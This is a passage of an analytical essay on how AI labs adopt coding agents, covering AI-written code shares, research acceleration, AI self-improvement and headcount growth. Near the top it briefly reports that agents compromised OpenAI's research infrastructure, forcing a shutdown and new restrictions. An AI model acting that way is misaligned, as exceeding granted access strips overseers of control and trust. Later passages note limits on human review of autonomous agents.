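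When agents successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, they still needed human intervention at least once in over half of them. Agents did little high-level planning, but they now provide some of the help that colleagues used to give one another. Researchers post fewer questions in a main support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

Agents also disrupted OpenAI's work. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with new restrictions, and reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. On August 7, OpenAI imposed more restrictions on its newest model, Astra. Within a week, researchers had moved most of the affected computing power to other models,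 though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they put off.

### Dates for the four stages

The dates for ordinary companies are the earlier estimates.

| Stage | Lopopolo's team | OpenAI's engineers | Typical ordinary software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | By June 2025 | By April 2025 | First half of 2025 |
| General use | From the start, by rule | December 2025 to March 2026 | Mid-2026 |
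| Reorganized work | About February 2026 | Under way | 2028 |
| Output gain | By December 2025, in merged code | More code and experiments by August 2026; research output unknown | 2028 |

OpenAI's engineers took eight to eleven months after Codex came out to reach general use, a few months longer than Anthropic's took with their own agent. They were hardly ahead of the mandate company, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI's figure measures which AI tool its engineers used, not how much of their code AI wrote.

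Lopopolo's team had largely reorganized by February 2026, when Codex could build and merge a new feature from a single request. If the team had made 95 percent of its adjustment by then, its τ was about two to three months. OpenAI as a whole was still changing how it worked in August 2026, 16 months after Codex's release, so its τ must be more than five months. Both groups had the same models and worked for the same company, so starting with an empty codebase may matter at least as much as working at an AI lab.

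## AI-written code and research speed at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a test case for whether AI labs adjust quickly because they are small, since it belongs to one of the world's largest companies and works with that company's tools and rules. Coding agents became routine there later than at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the share of its code changes written mostly by AI then rose quickly, from 44 percent in April 2026 to 91 percent in September. In October, however, the lab reported that its AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

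A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI-assisted self-improvement with much of the recent progress in Gemini, Google's family of models. Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to research without making it faster overall.

### Google's share of AI-written code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. The share reached 50 percent in fall 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve AI-written code.

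These shares don't show how much more code Google produced. If AI only wrote code that engineers would otherwise have typed, the total stayed the same. If engineers wrote as much by hand as before and AI's code was all extra, the total grew by a factor of 1/(1 − share).

| Date | AI's share of Google's new code | Total code if AI's part was all extra |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 25% | 1.3 times |
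| Fall 2025 | 50% | 2 times |
| April 2026 | 75% | 4 times |

The true increase by April 2026 was probably between nothing and fourfold. Even a fourfold increase is well below the eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer at Anthropic, which overstates the gain in productivity.

Pichai estimated on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025 that AI had raised Google's engineering velocity by about 10 percent. AI was then generating more than 30 percent of new code. If all of that code had been additional, it would have raised the total amount of new code by over 40 percent. Most of it therefore either replaced code that engineers would have typed themselves or added little. Pichai made the estimate before agents were common at Google, so the gain may be larger now.

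Google's share of AI-written code wasn't far above that of other companies in 2025. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed that year, EconoTimes reported. Sonar's figure relies on people's estimates, and its definition is broader than Google's because it includes assistance. Still, one might expect a company that builds its own models to have a clearer lead.

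### When a rival has the better tool

Google keeps most of its code in one huge shared repository and has its own systems for building, testing and reviewing it. An agent designed for ordinary repositories has to be adapted before it can work there. Google's engineers can adapt it themselves, which is the advantage a lab should get from making its own tools.

But a company that makes its own agent may be reluctant to let its staff use a rival's, because the rival's agent would see its private code and its own agent improves faster if thousands of employees use it and report problems. There was friction inside Google over whether staff could use Anthropic's Claude Code, and in 2026 the company worked to unify and speed up its internal coding tools.

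How much refusing hurts a company depends on how good its own agent is. Google had spent several difficult years behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (موريس, 2026), an Arabic version of a Financial Times interview with Kavukcuoglu. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a leading lab, and Gemini researchers hung the analysis at their desks as motivation.

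An ordinary software company can switch to whichever agent is best that month, but a lab that builds its own tools can be slowed down when a rival's are better. The usual argument that labs adjust faster leaves this out. It also complicates the comparison with Anthropic, because if Google's engineers got an equally good agent several months later than Anthropic's did, some of their delay was spent waiting for the tool rather than adjusting to it slowly.

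### What the Argon report found

In the fall of 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its first model above the smaller, faster Flash class in more than seven months. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risks of automating machine learning research in its chapter on loss of control. Its first finding is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

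The qualification "end-to-end" is important because it refers to the whole process from an idea to a better model, including experiments, training and evaluation, rather than to single steps such as writing code.

Google DeepMind based this finding on an internal index of its models' capabilities, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. If research were speeding up, the scores of successive models should rise at an increasing rate, but Google DeepMind's index had risen at a steady rate.

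Argon scored above the trend. The lab attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment, so it did not count the score as evidence that AI was speeding up research. That is reasonable for a single model, since one high score could have many causes. But the explanation doesn't fully separate AI's effect from the others, because "organizational investment" could include rebuilding teams and tools around agents. In a J-curve, this is the intangible investment that precedes the gain.

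The size of Gemini 4 Argon's improvement depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It scores 53 on Artificial Analysis' independent index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). That is 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the Flash class, but only 12 more than the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had already made about half of the apparent gain.

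The report's second finding is that AI is automating some parts of research but people remain involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75 percent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did at least about 75 percent of the work rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. About 88 percent of changes still needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute directly.

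Because 91 and 88 percent add up to 179 percent, at least 79 percent of changes must have been both written mostly by AI and dependent on a person. In five months, the typical engineer at the lab went from writing much of the code to directing an agent that writes it. Anthropic's engineers had gone through a similar change, and the company's agents then spent most of their time waiting for people.

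Agents completed the remaining 12 percent of changes with little or no help. On GitHub, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests in September, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That figure includes drafts that may need a lot of human work before anyone merges them. If Google DeepMind counted first drafts, its share would probably be far above 40 percent.

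### Kavukcuoglu's account

Kavukcuoglu succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In the interview published on November 29, he attributed the lab's recent jump in capabilities and its faster releases to self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors. He also said Google would not give up human oversight.

Ten days earlier, he had said on the lab's own podcast that agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and used it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). He acknowledged that the lab was still far from a complete loop, in which AI could develop one generation of models after another without people. Google has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement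 came from automated research.

The faster releases are weak evidence of faster research. Google released four models between October 13 and November 18, but they all belong to the Gemini 4 family, with some tuned for speed and others for deep research. A lab can prepare several versions of a model at once, so the four releases may have come from one long research effort.

Kavukcuoglu's own account also points to slower causes. He told the Financial Times that the lab had decided six or seven months earlier which investments it needed, and that these had produced results one by one rather than making the lab good overnight. Morris also reports that Kavukcuoglu called Alphabet's control of its own chips, data centers, models and products a source of strength. These factors are closer to the computing power and organizational investment in the Argon report than to AI improving itself.

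Google had some reason to set a high threshold for "significant" acceleration in the safety report, because reporting it would probably have brought pressure for stricter safeguards. In the interview, Kavukcuoglu had a reason to sound impressive. The month before, Alphabet had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026.

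The Argon report is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's statement because it compares the pace of progress with an earlier trend, which he did not do. His statement could still be accurate if new advances are getting harder to find, since AI might then be doing much of the work that keeps progress steady. It could also describe a change that came too late for the report, whose figures on code end in September.

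### An adjustment still under way

Google DeepMind may not have finished adjusting. In April 2026, AI did most of the work on fewer than half of the lab's code changes. According to Kavukcuoglu, the lab chose the investments behind its autumn models at roughly the same time. Argon was therefore largely the product of a lab that had only begun to rely on agents. Any gain from the summer's changes should appear in later models.

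In the illustrative model, the labor spent adjusting to a tool can temporarily cancel out the tool's benefits. Suppose a lab spends a fifth of its labor on reorganizing, has a tool that will eventually raise its research output by 50 percent, and adjusts with a τ of one year. Nine months after getting the tool, it has completed 53 percent of the adjustment, and its output is 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.53), or 1.01 times the old level. Its capability index would show almost no acceleration, though output would reach 1.5 times the old level once the reorganizing was over.

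Anthropic's experience supports this explanation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so the result is less likely to reflect their assumptions.

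Anthropic reached general use of agents in about August 2025, a couple of months before the faster period began. If Google DeepMind reached the same stage around May 2026 and followed the same course, it would have begun to speed up in the summer, too late to make much difference to Argon. The comparison is rough, because METR divided the data at October 2025 and the true change may have come earlier or later.

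### Research steps that agents can't speed up

A less hopeful explanation is that writing code never limited the pace of the lab's research. If progress depends mainly on computing power, or on people's judgment about which ideas to try, then research will barely speed up even if agents write all the code, and reorganizing programming won't help much.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its agent that invents and tests algorithms, had made one important operation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent. Training runs are so expensive that a 1 percent saving is worth a lot of money, but it does little to speed up research.

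Computing power is the most likely bottleneck at Google. Teams compete for its scarce AI chips, and Kavukcuoglu, who is also Google's chief AI architect, helps settle their disputes. Google's explanation for Argon is consistent with this, since a lab limited by computing power should do better when it gets more. Google's products and cloud customers also need chips. LinkedIn faced a similar conflict when Microsoft gave outside customers priority for Azure.

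Agents are also still weak at having original ideas, judging by a test from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking agents to invent a machine learning technique as useful as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best agents achieved only 15 percent of the improvement from the human-designed technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. The test covers a single technique, and the agents worked alone, whereas those at Google DeepMind usually have someone to guide them. But it suggests why people still choose the direction of research.

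Evidence from Anthropic makes it unlikely that a bottleneck stops every lab. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. A lab can also ease some bottlenecks by reorganizing. Letting agents run experiments, as Google DeepMind now does, could get more out of the same chips if the agents choose experiments well and keep the chips busy at night. A shortage of computing power may therefore limit the gain at Google without preventing it.

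### The limits of a capability index

Google DeepMind's research might also have sped up without the index showing it. Indexes of this kind commonly assume that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73 percent. A model already three units above the difficulty scores 95 percent, and one more unit adds only 3 points. As models improve, their scores on old tests become nearly the same, and the index depends on whether the lab adds harder tests.

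Each model's score also lies a little above or below the trend for reasons unrelated to the pace of research, such as its size. Suppose an index rises 12 points a year and models typically land within 3 points of the line. If research then goes 50 percent faster for six months, the index rises 9 points instead of 6. The extra 3 points are within the usual scatter, so nobody could be sure that research had sped up. Argon's score could be an early sign of acceleration or the result of a bigger budget, and one model isn't enough to tell which.

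Including unreleased models can help show whether progress has sped up. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, with no other change in pace. When METR included recent internal models, the estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Google DeepMind's index is internal, so it may already include such models. If it doesn't, the seven months without a new model above the Flash class left a large gap in the record when the lab's use of AI was growing fastest.

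In the same example, doubling the pace for a full year would add 12 points, four times the usual scatter, so even a coarse index would show it. Google DeepMind has therefore probably not had an acceleration as large and long as the one METR estimates for Anthropic, but it could have had a smaller or more recent one.

The most likely main reason for the steady trend is that the lab had not finished adjusting, because it changed how it wrote code so soon before Argon. An early gain would have been hard to see in the index, and a shortage of chips may have made that gain smaller. The next few models should make the cause clearer. If the share of changes that need repeated human help falls well below 88 percent and the index still rises at its old rate through 2027, a bottleneck outside programming will be the better explanation. If the index starts rising faster while the lab's computing power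 grows no faster than before, adjustment probably caused the delay.

### Dates for the four stages

The dates for the other organizations are the earlier estimates, with METR's finding added for Anthropic.

| Stage | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI's engineers | Typical ordinary software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | By May 2025 | By February 2025 | By April 2025 | First half of 2025 |
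| General use | About May 2026 | About August 2025 | December 2025 to March 2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Reorganized work | Under way | Under way | Under way | 2028 |
| Output gain | No significant gain in research speed by October 2026 | Research about twice as fast by October 2026, with wide uncertainty | Research output unknown | 2028 |

Google opened its coding agent Jules to the public in May 2025, so at least some of its staff had used an agent by then. The date of general use is less certain because it is based on the assumption that general use began when about half of the lab's code changes were mostly written by AI. Most engineers may have used agents for smaller parts of their work before that, so general use could have begun as early as late 2025.

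Google DeepMind was still reorganizing seventeen months after May 2025, so its τ is more than five months, the same minimum as OpenAI's. Its general use of AI was only slightly ahead of the typical ordinary software company's. It was behind the company with the mandate, which already relied on AI about as heavily in April 2026 as Google DeepMind did in September.

This delay would be expected if large size slows adjustment, but it doesn't prove that size was the cause. Google is also older than the other labs, and for much of the period its models were weaker than theirs. In 2026, the lab more than doubled its share of mostly AI-made changes in five months despite being part of a very large company, which is evidence against size as the main obstacle.

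## Headcount growth at AI labs and the cost of coordination

The argument that AI labs adjust quickly depends partly on their being small, and they are growing very fast. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026, and Anthropic from 85 at the start of 2023 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. As a lab grows, everyone has more colleagues to keep their work consistent with, and experienced staff have to train a stream of newcomers. Neither burden has visibly slowed the labs so far, but better AI models could be making up for the lost time.

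### Headcounts since 2023

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| 2024 | Just over 1,000 (May) | About 940 (December) |
| 2025 | Over 3,000 (mid-year) | About 1,800 (fall, inferred) |
| 2026 | About 4,500 (March) | About 5,300 (September) |

The Information reported the 2023 figures. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025) by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year. Anthropic's for 2024 and 2026 come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to go public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The inferred figure follows from Wilmers and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's staff had tripled in a year.

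Reports of Anthropic's size in 2026 conflict. The Information put it at around 3,000 people on a page last updated on May 18, which would mean that the company added 2,300 people in the next four and a half months. If Anthropic had grown steadily at the rate Wilmers and colleagues found, it would have had about 3,500 people by mid-May, so The Information's figure was probably a little out of date. The prospectus is the better source, because investors can sue a company over false statements in its prospectus.

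Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. To do so, it would have to add about 370 people a month, on top of replacing everyone who left. The deadline is still a few weeks away, so 8,000 is best treated as a target rather than an actual headcount.

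The new staff were to work mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales, but the report did not give a number for each. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to OpenAI's push to sell to businesses, so much of the growth may be outside research. Hiring a thousand salespeople would enlarge OpenAI without giving its researchers many more people to coordinate with.

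When Anthropic was much smaller, its leaders worried about growing too fast. In November 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that staff had grown from 300 to about 800 in the first seven or eight months of that year. Anthropic then slowed hiring to keep quality high, according to Contrary Research, and reached only 900 to 950 over the next three months. Two years later, Anthropic still maintained in its amended prospectus that the density of talent matters more than the amount, but by then it had more than five times as many employees.

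### Brooks's argument

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Someone has to divide up the work again, experienced programmers have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more people to talk to.

The last of these costs can grow much faster than the team. Among n people, the number of possible pairs is

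n(n − 1)/2

because each person can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice. The table compares that number with the links in a company that divides its staff into teams of ten. In this illustration, everyone coordinates with everyone else on their own team, and each team keeps up one link with each of ten other teams.

| Staff | Possible pairs | Links with teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
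| 770 | 296,000 | 3,850 |
| 4,500 | 10.1 million | 22,500 |
| 5,300 | 14.0 million | 26,500 |
| 8,000 | 32.0 million | 40,000 |

If OpenAI grows from 4,500 people to 8,000, the number of possible pairs will more than triple. But if the work is divided among teams, the links grow only in proportion to staff, at five per person. The number of possible pairs is therefore an upper bound, which a company would approach only if everyone's work affected everyone else's. It also overstates the coordination problem for research, because if half of a company's staff are researchers and engineers, the possible pairs among them are only a quarter of the company's total.

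Judging by Anthropic's calendars, coordination grows much more slowly than the upper bound. When the company tripled in size, the number of possible pairs of employees grew about ninefold, and each employee had three times as many potential contacts. But the median employee spent only 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. For someone who had spent 10 hours of a 40-hour week in meetings, that is 2 more hours, or 5 percent of the week. Meetings are only part of the time lost to coordination, since people also coordinate by chat and wait for decisions. Still, a loss of this size is small compared with the gains coding agents seem to offer.

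Dividing people into teams reduces coordination only if the teams' work is separate. If 800 teams all change the same tightly coupled program, any of them can break another's work, and the number of links that matter rises back toward the upper bound. Netflix split up its monolith for this reason. A growing lab may have to do a similarly large reorganization while it is adapting to agents.

### When half the staff are new

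If OpenAI reached 8,000 employees and 10 percent of the 4,500 people it had in March left along the way, it would have 4,050 of its earlier staff and 3,950 new ones. Nearly half the company would have been there for less than a year.

Anthropic has probably gone further. If its staff tripled in a year and 10 percent of the original employees left, newcomers made up about 70 percent of the company in the fall of 2026. Similarly, after little more than a year at OpenAI, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70 percent of his colleagues.

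Training newcomers can take a lot of time without making Brooks's prediction come true for a whole company. Suppose each newcomer at first produces half as much as an experienced colleague and takes up a tenth of one experienced person's time. In the OpenAI example, the newcomers would do the work of 1,975 experienced people, and training them would occupy 395. The company would produce as much as 5,630 experienced people, so output would rise 25 percent while staff rose 78 percent. Output per person would be 30 percent lower until the newcomers had learned the job.

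Brooks was writing about projects with a deadline, where newcomers may not become useful in time. A lab that expects to operate for years can accept a few months of lower output per person. But if its headcount keeps doubling every year, it always has a new group to train, and output per person may never fully recover.

Reorganizing demands more from the experienced half of the staff, because new employees seldom know which old tests matter or why a team needs approval before it releases something. In the illustrative model from the first section, reorganizing takes a fifth of all labor. If only the 4,050 longer-serving employees could do it, it would take about 40 percent of their time, and they would also be training newcomers. Fast hiring could therefore lengthen the adjustment lag even while it raises output.

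### Output per person in growing software teams

Research is mixed on whether programmers produce less in larger teams. In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer studied 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers and 580,000 commits. They measured how much text each commit changed, so a one-line fix counted less than a new feature. The larger the team, the less each member produced on average.

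To investigate why output per person fell as teams grew, they drew a network for each project linking developers who had edited the same files, as a rough measure of who needed to coordinate with whom. The decline tended to be steeper in projects where these links multiplied faster as the team grew. This supports Brooks's explanation and suggests that the decline depends on how a project divides its code.

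Open-source projects are an imperfect guide to companies because anyone can contribute once and never return. Suppose ten regular developers make 100 changes each, and 90 visitors then make one change each. The average falls from 100 to about 11, although nobody has slowed down. Popular projects attract more visitors, so part of the decline may come from these one-time contributors. In an earlier study of open-source projects, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found the opposite, that larger groups produced more per person.

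Facebook's record is closer to a lab's. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, by Savor and colleagues, reports that Facebook's engineering staff grew about twentyfold and its code about fiftyfold without a drop in output per engineer or in quality. The company's frequent small releases probably helped, since automated tests and staged releases replace some of the conversations people would otherwise need to have.

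Savor and colleagues measured output in lines of code, which can rise without any gain in useful work. Facebook's tools also improved as it grew, which may have offset a large loss of productivity from coordination. Even so, the result shows that a fast-growing software company can avoid the decline found in open-source projects if it keeps investing in its tools. This is encouraging for the labs, which also have a strong reason to build better tools. But a company that maintains its average output per engineer may still become slower to reorganize.

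### OpenAI from the inside

French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, when it had just over 1,000 people, and worked on the launch of Codex. By the time he left a year later, it had more than 3,000. He recalled that growth had broken almost everything about how the company ran, including communication, reporting lines, hiring and product releases. Most of its leaders were doing very different jobs than they had two or three years earlier.

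Much of the damage was in the shared code. OpenAI had no central committee to plan how its software fitted together, so whichever team was doing the work usually decided. Teams could start at once, but they often solved the same problem separately. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for tasks such as managing queues. Coding style also varied widely, from systems Google veterans built to handle huge numbers of users to throwaway notebooks written by new PhDs.

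The tools had not kept up either. French-Owen called the main server program a dumping ground, and the automated checks on the shared code failed more often than he expected. Some tests took about half an hour even when run in parallel. An agent that needs a test result before its next step would have to wait as a person does, so slow shared tests limit what agents can contribute.

Decisions within a team were still quick. When French-Owen joined OpenAI and asked for the next quarter's plan, there wasn't one, though the company had started making such plans by the time he left. Three or four groups had built prototypes of Codex without asking permission. The final team of about 17, including eight engineers, took Codex from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. When they needed help from the ChatGPT team, two experienced engineers joined them the next day.

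His account is one person's view of a company he had liked working for, and he was on one of its fastest projects. It still helps explain why Lopopolo's team reorganized so much faster than OpenAI as a whole. A team of 17 can avoid most coordination work when it builds something new, but not when it has to change a program that hundreds of other engineers also use.

### New hires and old habits

New hires might make reorganizing easier because they aren't attached to their employer's old routines. If such routines are what hurt the older factories in McElheran and colleagues' studies, a lab where most people arrived within the past year should have an advantage.

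But most newcomers arrive with habits from other companies. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior staff made up 27 percent of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and only 9 percent in 2026. Junior staff's share of all technical employees fell from 21 to 14 percent. At OpenAI, French-Owen noticed many engineers from Meta, and parts of the company's systems resembled Meta's.

Experienced hires need less training in programming, and they may already know how to run systems for hundreds of millions of users. But they may also expect the same review boards and approval rules they had at their last employer. Anthropic seems to be aware of the problem. According to Wilmers and colleagues, its hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on specialized expertise and the ability to carry out technical work.

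Newer employees gained more from autocomplete in the trials Galstian describes, but at the company with the mandate, developers who had been there longer did slightly better than average. They already knew the codebase, which may matter more with agents because someone has to know whether an agent's change fits the rest of the system.

New staff probably make it easier to start using a tool and harder to finish reorganizing around it. Using an agent every day takes little more than willingness, and people who join a company where everyone already uses agents will pick up the habit within weeks. But deciding which approvals to drop requires knowing what they were for. If so, hiring should shorten the time to general use but do little to speed up the later stages.

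### Agents and the number of people on a project

Agents could reduce coordination by letting fewer people do each project. A team of ten has 45 possible pairs. If agents allow three people to do the same project, there are only three pairs, and the team can settle most questions in one conversation. The four engineers who built Sora's Android version may have gained as much from having a small team as from the speed of the agents.

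In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of managers of machine learning staff and a fifth of managers of software engineers said AI had led them to cut hiring, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Administrative departments also stayed lean as the company grew, though outsourcing some routine requests also helped.

Anthropic still tripled in size, so it was evidently starting new work faster than agents reduced the staff needed for existing work. Smaller teams need less coordination within each project, but a company that moves the freed staff to new projects can end up with as many links between teams as before.

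Agents might also reduce the work of training newcomers, which is the part of Brooks's argument that matters most at these rates of growth. A new engineer can ask an agent how a piece of code works instead of interrupting the person who wrote it. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in a main support channel, even though the company has grown. This is only indirect evidence, since it doesn't show that new staff became productive sooner.

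Most of the work that agents add is supervision. An agent usually answers to one person, so this work grows in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent instead counted as another colleague under Brooks's formula, Anthropic, with six agent hours for every human hour, would have hundreds of millions of possible pairs. Supervision also falls on people whose attention is already scarce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees in nontechnical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

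Supervision is harder to divide than programming. A company can hire more reviewers, but each of them has to ask what a change is for and which other teams it might affect, which takes more coordination. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. This problem is already visible in the company's daily work, although prospectuses also list risks that are only hypothetical.

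Agents may also make duplicate code more common. When writing a new library takes an afternoon, an engineer has less reason to check whether another team has one. OpenAI already had half a dozen versions of the same thing when people wrote most of the code by hand. Agents can also merge duplicates, as Lopopolo's team had them do, but somebody still has to decide which version everyone will use.

Agents probably reduce coordination inside a team and increase it between teams. They make it easy to produce changes, so the people responsible for shared systems have more changes to handle.

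### Size and the pace of adjustment

The three labs reached general use of coding agents in order of size, smallest first. Anthropic did so in about August 2025, with fewer than 2,000 people. OpenAI's engineers followed between December 2025 and March 2026, when the company had between 3,000 and 4,500 people. Google DeepMind, which belongs to a far larger company, did so in about May 2026. But the labs also released their own coding agents in that order, so these three cases can't show whether size was the reason.

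Anthropic's growth since then is a better test of whether it adjusted quickly because it was small. If so, it should have slowed down as its staff tripled. Instead, merged code per engineer grew faster and, by METR's estimate, its models improved faster too. Better models and new ways of working outweighed any slowdown caused by the larger staff.

The loss from coordination could still be substantial. If agents doubled what each person could produce and coordination reduced that by a fifth, output per person would still be 1.6 times its old level, and the company would look successful. Measuring the loss would require comparing the company with a lab that had the same models but stopped hiring, and no such lab exists.

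Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes. In a comparison of ten large American technology and media companies in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), only Nvidia's was higher. But in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on computing and infrastructure as on its staff. Much of the increase therefore reflects how much computing power customers were willing to pay for, so it is weak evidence of how well the company's 5,300 employees work together.

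Anthropic has passed 5,000 employees, the size above which companies did worse at releasing software in DORA's 2019 survey. The causes DORA suspected, heavy approval processes and tightly coupled software, tend to build up as a company grows. If hiring is starting to slow the labs' adjustment, the slowdown should appear first in changes that many teams must agree on, such as replacing shared tests or deciding who may release code without approval. Small teams would keep launching new products in weeks, as the Codex team did in 2025 while the shared checks kept failing.
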